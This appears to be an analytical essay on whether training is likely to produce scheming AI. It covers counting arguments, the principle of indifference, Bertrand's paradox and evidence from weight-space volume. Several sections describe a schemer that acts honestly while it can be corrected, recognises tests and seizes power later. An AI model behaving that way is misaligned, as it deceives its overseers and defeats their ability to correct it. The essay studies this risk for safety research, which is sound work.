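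Alex Turner, first author on the power-seeking theorems, agreed in 2024 that the original argument counts functions when it should count parameterisations. He thinks it gives practically no evidence that pretraining followed by light fine-tuning would produce a schemer. A repaired version would have to estimate the volume of parameter space that leads to scheming, and he thinks anyone who understood networks well enough to do that could probably make basic contributions to the theory of generalisation. He has also suggested that his own theorems are irrelevant counting arguments.

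Turner doesn't claim that alignment is easy, and he excludes AIs that people deliberately train to act autonomously, which are the ones most likely to have long-term goals. Hubinger also thinks scheming is unlikely in a purely pretrained model, and he worries most about the training that comes afterwards. He says he has no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely in neural networks. They disagree more about how much weight to give an incomplete counting argument than about particular systems.

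### Are goals the right thing to be indifferent about?

Belrose and Pope think the deeper mistake is the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for coins and dice because people make them to be fair, but even there it fails if we describe the outcomes differently. For example, the possible orientations of a die in three dimensions aren't equally likely, since it almost never lands on a corner. And if we divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the rule gives every event a 50% chance.

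Belrose and Pope consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal for saving the principle of indifference, which is to apply it only to the variables that explain the others. If an AI stored a goal in one place and its behaviour followed from that goal, we could assign equal probability to each possible goal. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism and reject it. They think that an AI learns many habits that different situations activate, and that "goal" is a label people put on the resulting behaviour. If so, training does not select from a separate list of goals.

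Even an explicit objective inside a system may not be the goal it pursues. In their example, a hospital's software asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to cause a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the software might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. It would be exploiting the classifier's errors, not plotting to take over the hospital to prevent lawsuits.

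This is a good reason to distrust uniform draws from a list of goals. But the question about scheming remains, because we can describe scheming entirely as behaviour, with the AI cooperating while people can correct it and taking power when they can't. A commenter on the post makes a similar point about chess. We could describe a chess program with a giant table of moves, but "it is trying to win" describes nearly the same behaviour much more briefly. We can use that description without settling what the program's goal consists of.

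Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objections to counting can't justify such a low number. Refuting a bad argument should only return someone's estimate to what it was before the argument raised it, and that need not be near zero. To get to 0.1%, they need evidence that training selects against schemers. They briefly offer some. For example, they argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But a useful language model also has to react sharply to small changes, such as a "not" in an instruction. The general tendency may make scheming less likely, but we would have to measure by how much.

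### Did the counting argument deserve to lose?

In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith accepts that his reasoning would once have given significant weight to overfitting, but he doesn't think that would have been unreasonable before anyone had the evidence. Suppose we learn that Bob went golfing last week in a city with a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess that he went to the cinema, but Carlsmith doubts that this mistake should much change our guess about the restaurant.

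Bob's afternoon should probably change our estimate somewhat. It is evidence that the number of venues is a poor guide to what he does, so we might move from 90% for Chinese food towards a third. It gives us no reason to go far below a third, unless we find something that golf and Mexican food have in common and that Chinese food lacks. Carlsmith asks for the equivalent for training, which is a property that generalising networks have, that training favours, and that schemers lack. Behaving the same way on new data doesn't clearly qualify, because a schemer could be pursuing the same goal on both the training data and the new data.

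Another reply to Belrose and Pope is that early attempts to train networks often went wrong, and people developed techniques to avoid overfitting. The fact that today's networks rarely overfit badly is therefore no evidence that it was unreasonable to expect the problem. Comparable techniques for preventing scheming may not exist yet. A related comment on the post disputes the claim that deep learning favours networks that generalise as humans want. The commenter says that when a network generalises badly, developers work out what was missing from the data, collect more and try again, and that they have become better over time at predicting what networks will do.

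The experiments on random weights partly support this. Typical random weight settings that fit a few hundred images did much better than chance on new images, even though no optimiser had selected them. But researchers had kept the designs and weight scales used in those experiments because they work, and networks with much larger random weights mostly compute complicated functions. So good generalisation is common among the designs and weight scales that people have chosen to use.

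This process is harder to apply to scheming because it relies on developers noticing failures. A developer can measure overfitting in minutes by testing the network on examples it hasn't seen. A successful schemer passes such tests, so developers could discard many designs that overfit and never learn which of the remaining ones produce schemers.

### Bertrand's paradox

Whatever we count, we still need a measure. Belrose and Pope cite Bertrand's paradox as an example of how the principle of indifference contradicts itself. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is drawn at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

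If we choose the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we place a corner of the triangle at one endpoint, the chord is longer than a side only if the other endpoint falls on the third of the circle between the other two corners.

If we instead choose the chord's distance from the centre at random, the answer is 1/2, because the chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes within half a radius of the centre.

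Finally, we could choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The midpoint then has to land in an inner disc with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

All three methods treat something as equally likely, and nothing in the words "random chord" tells us which to use. In a circle the answers are at least similar. In many dimensions they can be wildly different. We can ask the same question about a sphere, with "longer than a side" meaning longer than $\sqrt{3}$ times the radius:

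| What is chosen at random | Circle | Sphere in 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| The endpoints | 1/3 | about $10^{-64}$ |
| The distance from the centre | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The midpoint | 1/4 | about $10^{-301}$ |

In 1,000 dimensions, two random endpoints are almost always nearly at right angles as seen from the centre, so the chord between them is about 1.41 radii long, less than the required 1.73. A random midpoint almost always lies near the surface, so its chord is short.

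The paradox disappears once we know the process that produces the chords. If someone tosses long straws from a distance onto a floor with a small circle drawn on it, the answer for the straws that cross the circle is 1/2. For AI goals, the process is training, and "a random goal" is as incomplete a description as "a random chord" until we take that process into account. This objection applies to counts that suggest most goals are safe as well as to counts that suggest most are dangerous.

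### Small under nearly every measure

One commenter on the post defends counting arguments against this objection. The commenter agrees that every such argument needs a measure, but says that under all the reasonable ones, most AIs would care about something other than human values. On this view, friendly goals are common only if someone builds a lot of specific information into the measure. A claim that held under every reasonable measure would be much harder to dismiss than an answer to Bertrand's problem, which changes with the method used.

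This seems right as a claim about priors. Suppose that friendly goals have a share between $2^{-200}$ and $2^{-50}$ under every measure anyone can think of. Then an AI needs at least 50 bits of information to end up with a friendly goal, and it would be foolish to expect such a goal from a process that had nothing to do with people. Anyone who assigned friendly and unfriendly goals equal prior probability would have to justify treating one small group of goals so differently from the rest.

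But training isn't one of these measures, and it has a lot to do with people. Under every natural measure over weights, almost no networks can write an English sentence either. Another commenter on the post asks why the argument doesn't also rule out speech synthesis, or assistants that follow instructions in other languages after instruction training in English. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that even the small language model Pythia 31M is 1.2 billion bits away from a random draw. The true figure may be much lower, but 200 bits would still be a very small part of it.

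In high dimensions, a tiny change to a measure can reverse a ratio, as in the example where every coordinate's mean shifted by 0.05, and this can happen even when one share is far smaller. Suppose a goal has a million independent Gaussian coordinates, and friendly goals lie on one side of a flat boundary and have a share of $10^{-100}$. If we shift every coordinate by about 0.043 standard deviations towards the friendly side, the unfriendly goals have a share of $10^{-100}$ instead. All the natural measures could give the first figure without telling us anything about the second, because none of them includes the shift.

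The direction of the shift matters, though. A shift of the same length in a random direction would typically change the share of friendly goals by a factor of two or three, leaving it near $10^{-100}$. So a large shift away from the prior doesn't necessarily move towards friendly goals.

A participant in the debate about measures drew a comparison with DNA. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Evolution still often produces intelligent animals with legs, because legs are useful. Whether "doesn't harm people" is more like having legs or having one particular pattern of spots depends on what training selects for, which we can't infer from the fraction of sequences that produce legs.

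### A schemer passes the accuracy test

The volume experiments are the best available measurements of which kinds of networks make up most of the weight settings that fit the training data. They mostly test accuracy on examples from the same source as that data. A schemer and an honest AI may give the same answers there, since the schemer is trying to look honest.

Suppose that 99% of the weight settings that fit some training data also generalise well. In one world, 98% are honest and 1% are schemers. In another, 1% are honest and 98% are schemers. The remaining 1% generalise badly either way. An accuracy test would give the same result in both worlds, so we can't infer from the 99% which one we are in.

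The argument that random fits generalise does not rule out schemers that never make a revealing mistake. It relies on the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, the chance that a network with error rate $\varepsilon$ gets all $m$ training examples right. If a schemer recognises every test, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the factor is 1, however large $m$ is. If schemers start out with an advantage of $2^{100}$ and give themselves away on one training example in a thousand, about 69,000 examples would cancel the advantage. At one in a million, it would take about 69 million. These figures assume that training samples the remaining networks by volume.

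Ordinary mistakes about goals are different from scheming. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which a commenter describes under the post, an AI learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of going for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this. Many other strange goals would also have fitted the new data, so the result is evidence against expecting a wrong goal merely because so many wrong goals are possible. But this AI couldn't have schemed. An AI that wanted to go right, and knew that its trainers wanted it to get the coin, could have collected the coin in every training episode.

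The optimistic inference from "most fits generalise" to "most fits are benign" has the same gap. Belrose and Pope say that evolution and SGD only have to produce systems that behave the right way "in all scenarios they are likely to encounter". A commenter on the post points out that this holds at most for scenarios like those in training. Another mentions that fertility has fallen to 0.78 children per woman in Korea and 1.0 in China. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and the drives it gave them had that effect for a very long time, but they often don't in modern conditions.

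Tests on unfamiliar data give some evidence against scheming but don't rule it out. Belrose and Pope cite John Miller and colleagues, who found that accuracy on one dataset predicts accuracy on fairly different-looking datasets very well. A commenter thinks that their main figure compares two kinds of test accuracy, and that training accuracy might be a less reliable predictor. Unlike an image classifier given photographs from a new source, a schemer would have a reason to behave differently on purpose once it had a chance to gain power, so the situations that matter most would be the least like a random sample of new data.

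Some of the evidence about weights also applies to scheming. It shows that counting functions is useless for predicting what training will produce. The poisoned image classifier's smaller local volume suggests that scheming may be at a disadvantage, if it too requires a special exception. But the classifier had to give wrong answers on a whole class of pictures during training, whereas a schemer would give right answers throughout and might decide when to stop by using the same general reasoning that makes it useful.

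### What a sound version would need

Suppose we divide the high-reward AIs into schemers and non-schemers. Scherlis and Belrose's formula for two regions then gives the odds of getting a schemer, if we split the starting measure into a number of behaviours and an average volume for each:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{schemer})}{\Pr(\text{non-schemer})} = \frac{N_s}{N_n} \times \frac{v_s}{v_n} \times \frac{f_s}{f_n}$$

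Here $N$ is the number of distinct behaviours of each kind, $v$ is the average starting measure of the weight settings that produce one such behaviour, and $f$ is again the average factor by which training raises the density. The strict counting argument estimates $N_s/N_n$ and treats the other two ratios as 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that schemer behaviours are $2^{100}$ times as numerous as non-schemer behaviours, each has on average $2^{-80}$ times the volume, and training favours non-schemers by a factor of $2^{30}$. A schemer is then $2^{100-80-30} = 2^{-10}$ times as likely as a non-schemer, or about a thousand times less likely. If the volume ratio is $2^{-60}$ instead, a schemer is about a thousand times more likely. Estimates of local volume can be wrong by millions of orders of magnitude, so nobody can currently tell these cases apart by estimating the volumes separately.

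To argue that training will probably produce a schemer, one would have to show that the other two ratios don't cancel out the schemers' greater number. This requires estimating how much the extra reasoning reduces volume and reward in an AI that needs much of the same reasoning for its ordinary work. It also requires evidence that playing along in training serves a wide range of goals. The starting measure should be the one that applies when scheming might begin, which for a large language model probably covers the region around the pretrained weights rather than the space of all possible networks.

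An optimist needs the same three ratios. High test accuracy can't supply them, but repeated training runs could. To tell schemers from honest AIs, the experimenters would have to put each trained AI in situations where the two would act differently, and have good reason to believe that it couldn't recognise them as tests. If 300 independent runs produced no schemers under those conditions, the probability of getting one from that training process would be below 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the number of weights or possible goals.
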